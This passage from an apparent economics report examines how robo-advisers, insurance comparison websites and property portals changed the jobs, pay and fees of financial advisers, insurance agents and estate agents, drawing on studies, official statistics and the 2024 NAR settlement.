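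After three years, 90.6% of the clients with the better advisers were still in the service, against 86.8% of the others. The gap was wider among clients whose average return was negative, who left at a rate of 0.62% a month with the worse advisers and 0.43% with the better ones. The software picked the investments, so the choice of adviser had almost no effect on returns. The meeting records suggest that the difference came from how advisers kept in touch with clients. The better advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client and the others 115, and nearly all of the extra time came from meetings that the adviser had arranged. The worse advisers talked to clients more only after markets had fallen, which was too late to keep some of them.

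Every client in the study had an adviser, so the study cannot show how many would have stayed with software alone. At Wealthfront, which had no advisers, 98% of the clients who joined after it lowered its minimum kept their accounts open until the data ended, less than eight months later. At Vanguard, about 96% stayed for a full year. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and the two services may attract different people. Vanguard's average client was 64 and had $758,000 in the service.

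The researchers estimate that having a better adviser was worth as much to a client as a one-off gift of 9.6% of their wealth. Their model treats staying with the service as a sign that the client benefits, but a persuasive adviser could also keep people in a service that was bad for them. Here, staying was probably good for most people, because the service was cheap and well diversified, and the most common reason for leaving was "wants to self-manage". The same skill at keeping clients could do harm at a firm that sold expensive funds.

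Human involvement may help sell advice without improving it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large German savings bank, found that having a person involved in AI-based advice benefited customers largely through its emotional appeal.

### Why firms combined the two

Services that combine automated advice with human advisers earned about 64% of the world's robo-advice revenue in 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). They probably had a smaller share of the clients, since they charge more and attract larger accounts. In *Robos That Come With a Human Touch*, Huang (2026) reviews such services from Fidelity, J.P. Morgan, Merrill, SoFi and others, including Betterment, which began as a digital service.

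Software made advisers cheaper by taking over the work of building and maintaining portfolios. Vanguard's average client had $758,000, paid about $2,275 a year at 0.30%, and took up roughly two hours of meetings. An adviser with 200 such clients would bring in about $455,000 a year and spend some 440 hours in meetings, leaving plenty of time for preparation and paperwork. That revenue isn't far below the $600,000 per adviser that Merrill earned in 2000, at a much lower price to each client.

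A client with $50,000 pays $150 a year at the same 0.3% rate, which covers very little of an adviser's time. Vanguard gave clients with larger accounts their own adviser and let the rest talk to whoever was available in a shared pool, much as Merrill had done with its call centre. Automation made investment management available to people with $500, but advisers still gave most of their personal attention to clients with several hundred thousand dollars.

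### Jobs and pay since 2010

The table shows the official figures for personal financial advisers. The 2010 figures come from the 2012–13 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook, and the 2025 figures come from the current edition. The 2018 total comes from the trade magazine Financial Advisor and the 2024 total from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, both of which repeat the bureau's numbers.

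| Year | Employees and self-employed | Employees only | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 206,800 | – | $64,750 |
| 2018 | 271,700 | – | – |
| 2024 | 326,000 | 270,480 | $102,140 |
| 2025 | 299,400 | 266,800 | $105,070 |

The number of advisers rose by 58% between 2010 and 2024, while robo-advisers grew from almost nothing. Some of the increase came from stockbrokers who switched from charging for trades to charging a percentage of assets. But there is no sign that robo-advisers reduced the total. This is unsurprising because many of their early customers were people human advisers would have turned away, and the largest service hired its own advisers.

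The software firms created few jobs. In 2017 Betterment reported 306,000 customers and Wealthfront 171,000, and each had between 100 and 200 employees, according to D'Acunto and colleagues. Those numbers of customers include people who signed up but never deposited anything.

In 2025 the total fell by 26,600, or 8%. This could be the start of a decline, but most of the drop is in the less reliable part of the count. The number of employees fell by only 3,680, according to second-hand copies of the payroll figures in Trade Colleges' *Personal Financial Advisors* and Hakia's *How Much Is the Average Financial Advisor Salary?*. The other 23,000 or so come from the rest of the bureau's estimate, which relies partly on the erratic household survey. But the payroll survey is slow to reflect changes, so a real fall in 2025 would barely show in it yet.

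The Bureau of Labor Statistics has sharply lowered its forecasts for the number of financial advisers. It expected growth of about 17% between 2023 and 2033. A year later it expected 10% over the following decade, and its latest projection is 1% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. It now projects 303,500 advisers in 2035, 22,500 fewer than it counted for 2024. The bureau says AI tools may moderate demand, although it expects many people to keep using human advisers for complicated matters. If AI assistants caused any fall in 2025, they did in a year or two what robo-advisers had not done in fifteen, but one year of noisy figures is not enough to establish this.

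Advisers' median pay rose 62% between 2010 and 2025, against 51% for all employees, which took it from 1.9 to 2.1 times the overall median. A selection effect is less likely here than for travel agents, because the occupation was growing and did not lose its lowest-paid members in large numbers. The stock market is a more plausible cause. Share prices rose several-fold over those years, and advisers who charge a percentage of assets earn more when prices go up, even without new clients or skills. The median adviser at an investment firm earned $120,870 in 2025, compared with $96,010 at a bank and $84,500 at an insurer. One adviser in ten earned more than $357,020.

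### Britain's ban on commission

Until the end of 2012, most British clients paid nothing up front for investment advice. The company whose fund or pension they bought paid the adviser, often around 3% at the start and 0.5% a year afterwards, and recovered the money through higher charges. From January 2013 the regulator banned these payments on new investment advice, and advisers had to agree a fee with each client. The regulator also made advisers pass harder exams, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate.

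The number of advisers fell from roughly 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, before the ban began, and then levelled off. Older advisers retired instead of sitting exams, and several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers. Robo-advisers had hardly any British customers then, so they cannot have caused the fall.

A fixed amount of work costs a small investor proportionally more. If advice takes ten hours at £150 an hour, the £1,500 bill is 1% of a £150,000 pension but 15% of £10,000 in savings. When advisers earned commission, larger sales could pay for smaller ones. The Financial Advice Market Review, published by the Treasury and the regulator in 2016, found that the share of firms asking for a portfolio of at least £100,000 had risen from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. FinTech Global's *Hybrid advice* still gives £100,000 as the usual minimum for full financial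 planning, though it was reporting the views of a company that sells advice software.

The evidence that the ban itself left people without advice is mixed. A 2014 review for the regulator by the consultancy Europe Economics found that most advisers were willing to take on more clients, and that product charges had fallen by at least as much as the old commissions. In the regulator's surveys, the share of adults who had received regulated advice in the past year rose from 6% in 2017 to about 8% in 2020. No comparable survey exists from before the ban, so nobody knows how many people gave up advice because of it. Some of those who did had probably been getting a sales pitch rather than advice, like the Indian life insurance customers.

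Percentage fees had steered American advisers towards wealthy clients even without a ban like Britain's. The British rule mainly showed the cost of advice to people who had never been billed for it, as travel agents' service fees had done. In the 2016 review, officials hoped that software would serve people who thought the fees were too high, and the regulator set up a unit to help firms develop automated advice.

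## Insurance agents and price comparison websites

Price comparison websites made one common kind of American life insurance 8% to 15% cheaper in the late 1990s. The number of American insurance agents grew anyway, from 381,000 in 2002 to 572,600 in 2025, although since 2010 their pay has risen more slowly than other workers'. Comparison sites became much more important in Britain, where by 2012 they brought car insurers more than half of their new customers and charged a fee for each one.

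### A simple policy and a complicated one

Term life insurance is among the simplest kinds of insurance because its price depends mainly on the chance that the customer dies during the term. If a 40-year-old has a 0.2% chance of dying this year, the expected payout on $250,000 of cover is $500. At 5% interest, the insurer needs about $476 at the start of the year to have $500 by the end. Each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit, so prices differ between companies. An agent selling this policy asks about age, health and smoking, collects quotes and handles the application.

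Customers with whole life insurance can borrow against the savings in the policy, or cancel it and withdraw them, minus a fee. Two policies with the same premium can have very different savings and fees, so a list of prices doesn't help much. Business cover is even harder to compare. A bakery may need to insure its building, its staff against injury and itself against liability to customers who fall ill, and somebody has to work out those risks before asking for a quote. Agents also help with claims, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Sales Agents*.

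The comparison sites that appeared around 1996 automated the search for term life insurance. Customers answered the medical questions online and got dozens of quotes within seconds, something only brokers could do before. Almost none of the sites sold policies themselves, so customers still bought from an ordinary seller and took a blood test if the insurer required one. The sites also did nothing to persuade people who had not thought about life insurance to buy it.

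### Did the sites lower prices?

The average price of a one-year renewable term policy fell from $3.20 per $1,000 of cover in 1993 to $2.50 in 1997. *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2000) examined whether price comparison websites caused the fall, using yearly surveys by LIMRA, an insurance research organization. Each survey covered about 30,000 life policies from 35 to 50 insurers. From these, the study used 10,812 term policies that lasted five years or less and covered one person. The surveys recorded each buyer's age, sex, smoking habits, state and occupation, so the study could compare similar policies for similar people. On that basis, term insurance was about a quarter cheaper in 1997 than in 1992.

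LIMRA had not asked buyers whether they used the internet, so the researchers used a survey of almost 100,000 people by Forrester, a market research company, which asked how long each person had been online. They calculated the share of each group, such as people of a certain age in a certain state, that was online each year, and assigned each insurance buyer the share for their group. Prices fell more for groups with a larger share of internet users.

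| Group | Online in 1997 | Change in term life prices, 1992 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| California, Virginia, Washington | almost 40% | −27% |
| Alabama, Louisiana, Kentucky, Arkansas | about 25% | −12% |
| Professionals, students, military | 49% | −28% |
| Machine operators, service workers, farmers | 22% | −20% |
| Under 30 | 46% | −30% |
| Over 45 | 34% | −13% |

The falls in the table are slightly smaller than those in the paper, which treats differences in logarithms as percentages and so gives 32% for the first group.

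These groups differ in many ways besides internet use, so the main analysis sets aside nationwide price changes. Prices fell fastest for the groups that went online fastest, whereas the same kind of test found no local effect of online shopping on travel agencies. When the share of a group that was online rose by 10 percentage points, its prices fell by about 2% to 5%, depending on how the researchers defined the groups. From these results, Brown and Goolsbee estimate that the growth of the internet between 1995 and 1997 cut term prices by 8% to 15%.

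Whole life policies are a useful check because the sites did not cover them. By 1995, term and whole life prices had both fallen about 7% from their 1992 levels. Over the next two years, term prices kept falling, while whole life prices returned to their 1992 level. Groups that went online faster paid no less for whole life. From 1992 to 1995, when the internet was spreading but there were hardly any comparison sites, internet use had no detectable effect on term prices. Allowing for falling death rates, which could also have made life insurance cheaper, barely changed the result.

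This is good evidence that the sites lowered prices, but the researchers did not know which insurer sold each policy, so some customers may have saved money by choosing companies with worse service.

### Why prices spread out first

If nobody compares prices, every insurer can charge a high price. Suppose they all charge $500. When a few buyers start using a comparison site, one insurer may cut its price to $400 to win them, while the others keep charging $500 to everyone else. The average price falls, but the gap between insurers widens. Once most buyers compare, the expensive insurers have to cut their prices as well, and the gap shrinks.

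Brown and Goolsbee found that the spread of prices within a group grew until about 5% of its members had researched insurance online, and then narrowed. This result is weaker than the one on average prices, because online research explained only about 3% of the differences in spread between groups.

### What the study leaves out

Insurers' own agents sold 97.5% of the term policies in Brown and Goolsbee's sample, so buyers were using the new information to get better prices from much the same sellers. Brown and Goolsbee did not measure agents' jobs or pay.

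An agent on a percentage commission would have earned 8% to 15% less on each term policy if the rate stayed the same. But term policies brought in only $1.44 billion of the $9.6 billion in new premiums for individual life insurance in 1995, so even a 15% cut in term prices would have reduced total new premiums by about 2%. Agents also do not set prices, unlike the high-cost sellers that close in the search-cost model. Brown and Goolsbee expected buyers' savings, $115 million to $215 million a year on new policies, to come out of insurers' profits.

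### More agents, smaller pay advantage

The totals and median pay in the table come from editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile with figures for 2002, 2010, 2018, 2024 and 2025. The last column, from FRED, uses the household survey and leaves out the self-employed.

| Year | Employees and self-employed | Median pay of employees | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 381,000 | $40,750 | 347,000 |
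| 2010 | 411,500 | $46,770 | 342,000 |
| 2018 | 475,900 | $50,600 | 466,000 |
| 2024 | 568,800 | $60,370 | 435,000 |
| 2025 | 572,600 | $62,280 | 459,000 |

The number of agents did not fall in the first years of the comparison sites either. The employer survey counted 241,730 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and 274,830 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. Both columns in the table show clear growth since 2002, but since 2018 the total has risen by 97,000 while the number of full-time employees has fallen by 7,000.

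The share of agents who worked for themselves fell from about a quarter in 2002 to 12% in 2025. The number of self-employed agents fell from roughly 95,000 to 69,000, while the number of employees rose from about 286,000 to 504,000.

Agents' median pay, however, rose only 33% between 2010 and 2025, compared with 51% for all employees, so the typical agent went from earning about 1.4 times the overall median to 1.2 times. The household survey shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Median weekly pay for men working full time as agents rose 80% between 2000 and 2025, from $799 to $1,435, according to FRED, while the median for all full-time employees rose 109%.

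Between 2002 and 2025, the 10th percentile of agents' pay rose 72%, from $21,730 to $37,330, while the 90th percentile rose only 36%, to $138,140. A growing occupation takes on many low-paid beginners, who could hold down the median, but they would probably have slowed growth at the bottom more than at the top. Slow growth at the top would fit smaller commissions or a shift from commission to salaries, but the figures do not show which of these happened.

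### Why jobs did not follow prices

One possible reason is that agents often earn commission when a customer renews. Americans paid about $7 billion in renewal premiums on term life policies in 1995, nearly five times what they paid for new ones, so an agent with many existing clients could lose new business for years and still earn a living. This might delay a fall in jobs, but it cannot explain two decades of growth. Renewals also do little for beginners, many of whom left the job in the early 2000s because they could not build up enough clients, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

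The need to persuade people better explains the growth in agents' jobs. A healthy 35-year-old with children may need life insurance but has no deadline for buying it, and a comparison site only helps people once they have decided to look. In its current profile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for agents to last because insurers need a steady stream of new customers. Growing demand for other products may also have created jobs. In 2004 the bureau expected an ageing population to buy much more health and long-term-care insurance. The published job counts do not separate agents by product, so they do not show how much of the growth came from these products.

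State licensing probably matters less. Agents need a licence in every state where they sell, with separate licences for life and health insurance and for property insurance. These rules did not stop websites from sending customers to licensed sellers. Britain has regulated the sale of car insurance since 2005, and comparison sites still flourished there.

Agents also use the technology themselves. By the early 2000s their computers were linked directly to insurers, which made it faster to get quotes and process applications. This helped agents keep their customers, but it also let each agent serve more of them, which on its own would have reduced the number of agents needed. The bureau expected jobs to grow more slowly than insurance sales, partly because insurers were dropping agents who sold only for them. It also predicted that the internet "should not threaten jobs", which proved right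 about the number of jobs. Its latest projection, which does not mention AI tools, is that jobs will grow 3% between 2025 and 2035.

American agents may also have faced less competition from comparison sites than British ones did. By 2014, these sites had still not become established for car insurance in the United States, according to *Private motor insurance market investigation* (2014), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

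### British car insurance

The law requires British drivers to have insurance, so nobody has to persuade them to buy it. Insurers had been replacing brokers with their own phone lines and websites for about 20 years before the report. The first comparison sites opened in the early 2000s, and by 2012 they accounted for 55% to 65% of new business.

Price comparison websites sold about 23% of all policies, much less than their share of new policies, because most drivers stay with the same insurer. Of every 100 policies sold, about 59 were renewals and 41 were new. If the sites sold 23 of those 41, they had 56% of the new business.

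Brokers still sold just under a third of the ten largest insurers' policies by value. Many listed their own policies on comparison sites, where customers often could not tell a broker from an insurer. Small brokers could compete on price there without a big advertising budget. Other brokers turned to cover for young drivers, classic cars and modified cars. The Competition and Markets Authority did not count jobs, so its report does not show how many brokers left the trade. In its survey, 42% of drivers said they had first bought their policy by phone and only 7% in person, which suggests many of the remaining sales jobs were in call centres. Only 5% of the people contacted took part, so these percentages are rough.

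The sites made insurers compete harder on price, but they ranked policies without counting the price of extras, so some insurers included less in the basic policy to rank higher. Insurers paid out about £82 in claims for every £100 of premiums on basic cover, but only £7 for every £100 on optional cover for legal costs. A customer who chose the cheapest quote and then added extras could easily end up with a poor deal. A good broker might have warned them, though a broker who earned commission on the extras would have had a reason not to.

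### The websites are intermediaries too

In 2000, the insurance professor James Garven responded to Brown and Goolsbee's results by predicting that the internet would make insurance "even more highly intermediated", with comparison sites as the new middlemen (Garven (2000), in *Comments on "Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?"*), as later happened in British car insurance.

British comparison sites charged drivers nothing. The insurer paid a fixed fee for each policy sold, usually less than it would have spent finding the customer through its own advertising. Four sites dominated the market. A broker owned one, an insurer owned another, and an insurer owned half of a third site. The Competition and Markets Authority found comparison sites highly profitable, with operating margins of around 25%. They also spent heavily to attract customers. Moneysupermarket, one of the four, spent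 £78 million, or 43% of its revenue, on marketing in 2011.

The sites had power over insurers because many drivers looked at only one of them. A third of the comparison-site users in the authority's survey said they had used only one, and insurers' estimates ranged from 50% to 80%. An insurer that left a site would lose those customers, so most insurers were better off paying a higher fee than leaving.

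Some sites also had contracts that stopped insurers from offering a lower price anywhere else. If a rival site offered to cut its fee by £5 in return for a £5 lower price, the insurer would have to match that price on the site with the contract while still paying that site's full fee. Moneysupermarket made offers like this, and some insurers turned them down or withdrew because of their contracts with other sites. Rival sites therefore had little reason to cut their fees, and new sites could not attract drivers with lower prices.

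The authority banned these contracts in its *Private Motor Insurance Market Investigation Order 2015*, but still allowed sites to stop an insurer from charging less on its own website. The sites had argued that insurers would otherwise benefit from the sites' advertising without paying for it. PCTravel, the early American online travel agency, had a similar problem with airlines.

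## Estate agents and online property listings

Since the mid-2000s, free websites have shown Americans most of the homes for sale, so buyers no longer need an estate agent to find one. Yet the agents' trade body, the National Association of Realtors (NAR), had 88% more members in June 2026 than at the end of 2000. Travel agents lost almost half their payroll jobs in the first decade of that period. The number of estate agents rises and falls with the housing market, and so many people join in good years that typical earnings stay low. Commissions have fallen only slightly, and a 2024 legal settlement that many people expected to cut them has so far changed little.

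### How an American home sale works

The seller hires a listing agent, who enters the home in a multiple listing service, a database that local agents share. Other agents search it for homes that might suit their buyers. There were 484 of these databases at the end of 2025, 22% fewer than in 2018 (Mueller, 2026, *MLS, local Realtor associations counts continue to decline in 2025*). The number fell because databases merged, which does not mean that agents share fewer listings.

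The seller has usually paid both their own agent and the buyer's. On a $400,000 home with a 5% commission, the total is $20,000, often $10,000 for each side. Each agent then shares that money with their brokerage firm, so an agent who keeps 70% gets $7,000. Buyers rarely saw a bill, so they had as little reason to do without an agent as air travellers did before 1995.

From the 1990s until August 2024, NAR's rules required a listing agent to offer some payment to the buyer's agent before putting a home in the database. The offer could be tiny, but every agent searching on a buyer's behalf could see it.

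### What the portals opened up

NAR's public website, Realtor.com, was already showing listings in the 1990s. Trulia followed in 2005 and Zillow in 2006. These property portals let buyers search by map and compare photos and asking prices. Zillow also added an automatic estimate of each home's value, including homes not for sale.

Some traditional brokers tried to keep their listings away from brokers who worked mainly online. The Justice Department sued the National Association of Realtors in 2005 over rules that allowed this, and the association agreed to change them in 2008.

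Online portals took over much of the work of finding homes but little of the rest of an agent's job. An agent's duties also include pricing a home, showing it, presenting offers, settling disagreements between buyer and seller, and preparing contracts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The portals also had a reason not to drive agents out of business, because agents supplied most of their listings and paid them for advertising and introductions to buyers.

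### Agent numbers and the housing market

The table shows the membership of the National Association of Realtors (NAR) next to the payroll count of sales agents, which leaves out brokers and the self-employed. The membership figures up to 2016 come from NAR's *Membership Count by Month*. The later ones come from a NAR press release (2022), Miller's *Rounding NAR membership at the expense of transparency* (2026), and *Even in a Tougher Market, REALTORS® Are Holding Their Ground* (2026) by GAAR, the Albuquerque agents' association. The payroll figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, its May 2011 edition and WageDex.

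| Date | NAR members | Sales agents on payrolls (May) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 766,560 | – |
| End of 2005 | 1,265,367 | 150,200 |
| End of 2011 | 1,009,940 | 158,340 |
| End of 2016 | 1,233,704 | – |
| End of 2021 | 1.56 million | – |
| October 2022 (peak) | 1,600,886 | – |
| June 2025 | 1,463,352 | 193,370 |
| June 2026 | 1,439,163 | – |

Membership reached 1,370,758 in October 2006, a few months after Zillow opened, and had fallen 30% by March 2012. The housing market collapsed in the same years, so the portals may not have caused the decline. Membership then rose 66% by October 2022, while portals became the normal way to look for a home.

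The same thing happened before the web existed. Sales of existing single-family homes halved from 3.99 million in 1978 to 1.99 million in 1982, according to a chart in Yun (2005), in *REW Public Comment*. NAR membership peaked in February 1980 and had fallen 24% by May 1983. Membership usually starts to drop 18 to 24 months after the market cools, according to Florida Realtors (2024), partly because people who pay their dues remain members for the year even if they stop selling homes.

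The effects of prices and sales volumes are hard to separate because the two often rise together. Miller Samuel, a property appraisal firm, observed in about 2012 that membership followed house prices one to two years later. The firm had expected membership to be more closely linked to the number of sales, and suggested that the delay came from the time people take to join the trade once conditions improve.

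Americans bought 6.12 million existing homes in 2021 but only a little over 4 million in 2025, a fall of about a third. The median price rose from roughly $350,000 to $414,000, so the total value of homes sold, and with it the money available for commissions, fell by only about a fifth. Membership fell only 8% between the end of 2021 and June 2026. People kept joining during the slump, including 136,374 in 2023, according to RISMedia (2024).

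Other counts also show long-run growth. A Census Bureau survey that includes the self-employed found 517,536 agents and brokers in 2014 and 679,822 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Real estate brokers & sales agents*. But NAR membership may fall further. The association is planning its 2027 budget on 1.2 million members, as Han (2026) reports in *NAR directors hold 2027 dues at $156, refer ethics standard*. Miller, an appraiser and longtime critic of the association's figures, forecasts a low of 1 million in 2028, which would be 38% below the peak and a larger drop than the one after 2006.

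### Does an agent get a better price?

Agents often argue that they earn their commission by selling a home for more than its owner could. *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (2009), by the economists Igal Hendel, Aviv Nevo and François Ortalo-Magné, tested this using home sales in Madison, Wisconsin, from 1998 to 2004. It compared sales through the agents' database, where the usual commission was 6% ($12,000 on a $200,000 home), with sales through FSBOMadison.com, where owners advertised their own homes for about $150.

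Owners who sold through the website got prices at least as high as those who used an agent, even before deducting any commission. The researchers compared sales of the same house at different times, so the result does not simply reflect better houses on the website. But homes on the website took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all, and some owners gave up and hired an agent.

The sellers also chose for themselves whether to use an agent or the website. Hendel and colleagues found that patient sellers tended to choose the website, and patient people can hold out for a good price however they sell. A hurried seller might not do as well without an agent. Madison may also be unusual, since local people used its website exceptionally heavily. According to Mims (2010), in *The Superfluousness of Realtors*, Nevo expected the two ways of selling to coexist because they suit different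 people.

*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared homes that agents sold for clients with homes that agents owned. The data covered nearly 100,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. Agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than similar client homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 home, the price difference is $11,100.

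Commissions give agents a reason to hurry their clients. Suppose the commission is 6%, the buyer's and seller's agents split it equally, and each gives half of their share to their firm. The seller's agent then keeps 1.5% of the price. If waiting another ten days would raise the price by $10,000, the seller would gain $9,400, but the agent would gain only $150 and have to hold more viewings. The agent is therefore better off persuading the client to accept the first offer.

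Levitt and Syverson allowed for the size, location and many other features of each home, but agents may take better care of their own homes or improve them in ways the data miss, and they may be under less pressure to move by a certain date. Either could explain part of the 3.7% gap. However, the gap was wider where agents had a larger information advantage over their clients, as one would expect if clients accepted low offers because they knew less.

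The two studies are fairly consistent. Agents appear to know how to get a higher price, but a percentage commission gives them little reason to do so when selling someone else's home. So the average client gets a quicker and more certain sale, but probably no more money.

### Why sellers kept paying

Most sellers still did not take the cheaper route. In NAR's surveys, the share of sellers who sold without an agent fell from 21% in 1985 to 6% in 2024. Commissions fell from about 6.1% in 1991 to 5.1% in 2004, according to a 2005 GAO report that used figures from the industry publisher REAL Trends. Most later estimates are between 5% and 5.5%. The main fall therefore came before Zillow opened, and the rate barely changed as portals spread.

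One explanation is that people rarely buy or sell a home. Someone who flies four times a year can try a booking site on a cheap trip and learn from the mistakes, but a person who sells a house every ten or fifteen years has little chance to practise, and a bad mistake could cost far more than the commission. This explains why so many people want help, but it doesn't explain the price well, because a $20,000 bill is also a good reason to look for a cheaper agent.

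Cheaper agents had trouble competing because they depended on other agents to bring buyers. If one $400,000 home offers the buyer's agent 2.5% and a similar one offers 1%, the first sale pays $10,000 and the second $4,000. The agent may then show the buyer only the first home, a practice called steering. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Panle Jia Barwick, Parag Pathak and Maisy Wong, 2017) examined steering using about 650,000 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes with lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell. The researchers considered whether the sellers were less keen or the sellers' agents worked less hard, and concluded that buyers' agents were avoiding the homes.

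These effects are modest, and many sellers would accept a 5% lower chance of a sale to save several thousand dollars. But a new low-cost firm would struggle to win customers if its homes took longer to sell, and Barwick and colleagues found that such firms grew more slowly than other new firms. Portals should have weakened steering, since buyers could find the low-commission homes themselves and ask to see them.

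The listing rules mattered mostly because they supported this system. The number of agents rose after the portals and the 2008 agreement opened up the listings, which suggests that agents had not survived mainly by keeping listings secret. Until 2024, the rule about paying the buyer's agent kept that agent's fee in the seller's bill. Airlines could cut travel agents' commissions because a few companies paid all of them, but millions of home sellers each pay only once or twice in their lives and never bargain as a group.

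### Why easy entry keeps earnings low

A person can usually become an estate agent with a high school diploma, a short course and an exam. Because most agents work on commission, a brokerage risks little by taking on one more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 54% of agents and brokers were self-employed in 2024.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 homes sell each year for $300,000 each and the commission is always 5%, so agents share $15 million a year. If people keep becoming agents as long as they can expect to earn about $60,000, the town ends up with 250 agents. Each handles an average of eight "sides", where a side is the buyer's or seller's end of a sale. If prices then rise by half, total commissions rise to $22.5 million and newcomers join until there are 375 agents. The average agent still earns $60,000, but from only 5.3 sides. Sellers pay 50% more for the same service, and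 the extra money pays for agents to spend more time looking for clients.

This seems to happen in real cities. In *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?* (2003), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti compared American cities in 1980 and 1990. Where land became more expensive, more people worked as agents and each sold fewer homes per hour. Their typical pay, adjusted for inflation, did not change.

National figures from the Department of Justice's *Line Graph Of Agent Productivity And Real Commission Dollars Per Transaction* show the same pattern. Between 1979 and 1989, the average inflation-adjusted commission on a home sale rose 22%, from $8,125 to $9,874, while the number of sides per NAR member fell 20%, from 12.0 to 9.6. If the two sides split each commission equally, the average member brought in about $48,800 in 1979 and $47,300 in 1989. This balance between commissions and sales takes years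 to return after a shock. For the slump year of 1982, the same calculation gives only $29,800.

Easy entry also helps explain why the portals did not reduce the number of agents. If software halves the time that a sale takes but the commission stays the same, the example town still has $15 million to share and can support 250 agents, who have more time to look for clients. A cut in the commission rate from 5% to 3% would reduce the total to $9 million and the number of agents to 150.

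The typical member of the National Association of Realtors (NAR) earned $59,200 before expenses in 2025 and handled nine transaction sides (NAR, 2026). Members with at least 16 years' experience earned $88,500, while those with two years or less earned $8,000. Experienced agents get much of their work from past clients and their referrals, which newcomers don't have.

Even these figures are probably too high. Just over 4 million existing homes sold in 2025, which makes about 8 million sides, or fewer than six for each of the more than 1.4 million members, even if members handled every sale. New homes would add at most one more each. Yet the survey's median is nine, even though the median should be lower than the average in a trade where a few people sell a great many homes. Active agents are probably more likely to answer the survey, which had 4,947 responses the previous year (National Association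 of Realtors, 2025).

Agents on payrolls also earn less than they used to, after inflation. Their average pay was $52,090 in 2005, $51,170 in 2011 and $69,510 in 2025. That is a rise of 33% over 20 years, while consumer prices rose by about two thirds. Their median pay fell 6% between 2024 and 2025, to $52,830. It has risen only 8% since 2019, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation, according to WageDex. The recent weakness is most likely due to the slump in home sales. These agents are a minority, but there is no sign in their pay that the ones who remain have moved to more valuable work.

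### The 2024 settlement

In October 2023 a Missouri jury found that NAR and several large brokerage firms had conspired to keep commissions high, and awarded home sellers about $1.8 billion. In March 2024 NAR agreed to pay about $418 million over four years to settle the sellers' claims. Settlements by NAR and its co-defendants now total more than $1 billion, according to Miller.

The settlement also barred agents, from August 2024, from advertising a payment for the buyer's agent in the shared databases, and it required buyers to sign a contract stating their agent's fee before touring a home with the agent. In theory this removes much of the reason for steering. If the contract says 2.5%, the agent should earn that rate whichever home the client buys, and the client can bargain over the fee before the search begins.

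The average commission for a buyer's agent rose slightly, from 2.36% in the third quarter of 2024, when the rules took effect, to 2.43% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the online brokerage Redfin. On a $400,000 home, that is an increase of $280. These figures cover only part of the first two years, so commissions could still fall gradually.

The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Finds NAR Settlement Has Not Delivered Lower Costs* (2026) describes a survey of housing counsellors, who advise first-time buyers, that supports the same conclusion. The Federation campaigns for lower commissions and the survey collected counsellors' opinions, so this evidence is weaker than a record of fees. The Federation also warned about "pocket listings", homes that agents offer privately instead of putting them in the shared database. If these spread, buyers will no longer be able to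 rely on the portals to show most homes for sale.

Sellers may still pay the buyer's agent if they make the offer outside the database, and many have good reason to. A first-time buyer who has saved just enough for a deposit may not have another $10,000 for an agent, and a seller who refuses to help could lose that buyer to another seller. Buyers also sign the contract when they are eager to start looking at homes, and most don't know what a low fee would be.

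NAR's membership had been falling for more than a year before the settlement, so the settlement did not start the decline. If commission rates stay near their current level, house sales will probably matter more for the number of agents. The latest official projection, in O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, is that the occupation will grow more slowly than average between 2025 and 2035.

### Britain's lower fees

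British estate agents typically charge the seller between 1% and 1.5% of the price, plus sales tax. At 1.4%, the fee on a £300,000 home is £4,200, compared with £15,000 at an American rate of 5%. British people don't move house much more often than Americans, and a home is just as large a purchase for them, so the rarity of such a large purchase cannot be the main reason for the American fee. Easy entry into the profession cannot explain it on its own either, because agents in England don't need a licence.

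The biggest difference is that most British buyers have no agent. They look for homes on portals such as Rightmove, which a group of large estate agencies set up in 2000, and the seller's agent shows them round. A seller who chooses a cheap agent therefore doesn't have to worry that buyers' agents will avoid the home. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because British buyers and sellers each pay a lawyer to handle the contract, and American agents do part of that work.

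British sellers have had even cheaper options. Purplebricks, which opened in 2014, charged a flat fee of around £1,000, which most customers had to pay whether or not their home sold. It grew quickly at first, but in 2023 its owners sold it to a rival for £1. Most British sellers still use a conventional agent who gets paid only if the home sells.

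## Why some occupations shrank and others did not, and what happened to pay

Software took over part of the work in all five occupations, but only travel agents lost a large share of their jobs. Pay did not always rise and fall with employment. Travel agents' pay relative to other workers' is about the same as it was in 2000, while insurance agents' relative pay has fallen even though their numbers grew by half.

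| Occupation | What software took over | Who paid | Could sellers do without the intermediary? | Change in jobs | Median pay compared with all employees | Where the remaining work is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Finding and booking flights | Airlines, until 2002 | Yes, through their own websites and phone lines | −56%, 2000 to 2025 | 96% in 2000, 98% in 2025 | Cruises, expensive or complicated trips, groups, company travel |
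| Stockbrokers | Looking up prices, placing trades | The client, first by the trade and later by the year | No, but a broker's software can now handle the trade | +78%, 2000 to 2023, mostly bank staff | 2.1 times in 2010, 1.5 times in 2025 | Managing richer clients' savings, selling bank products |
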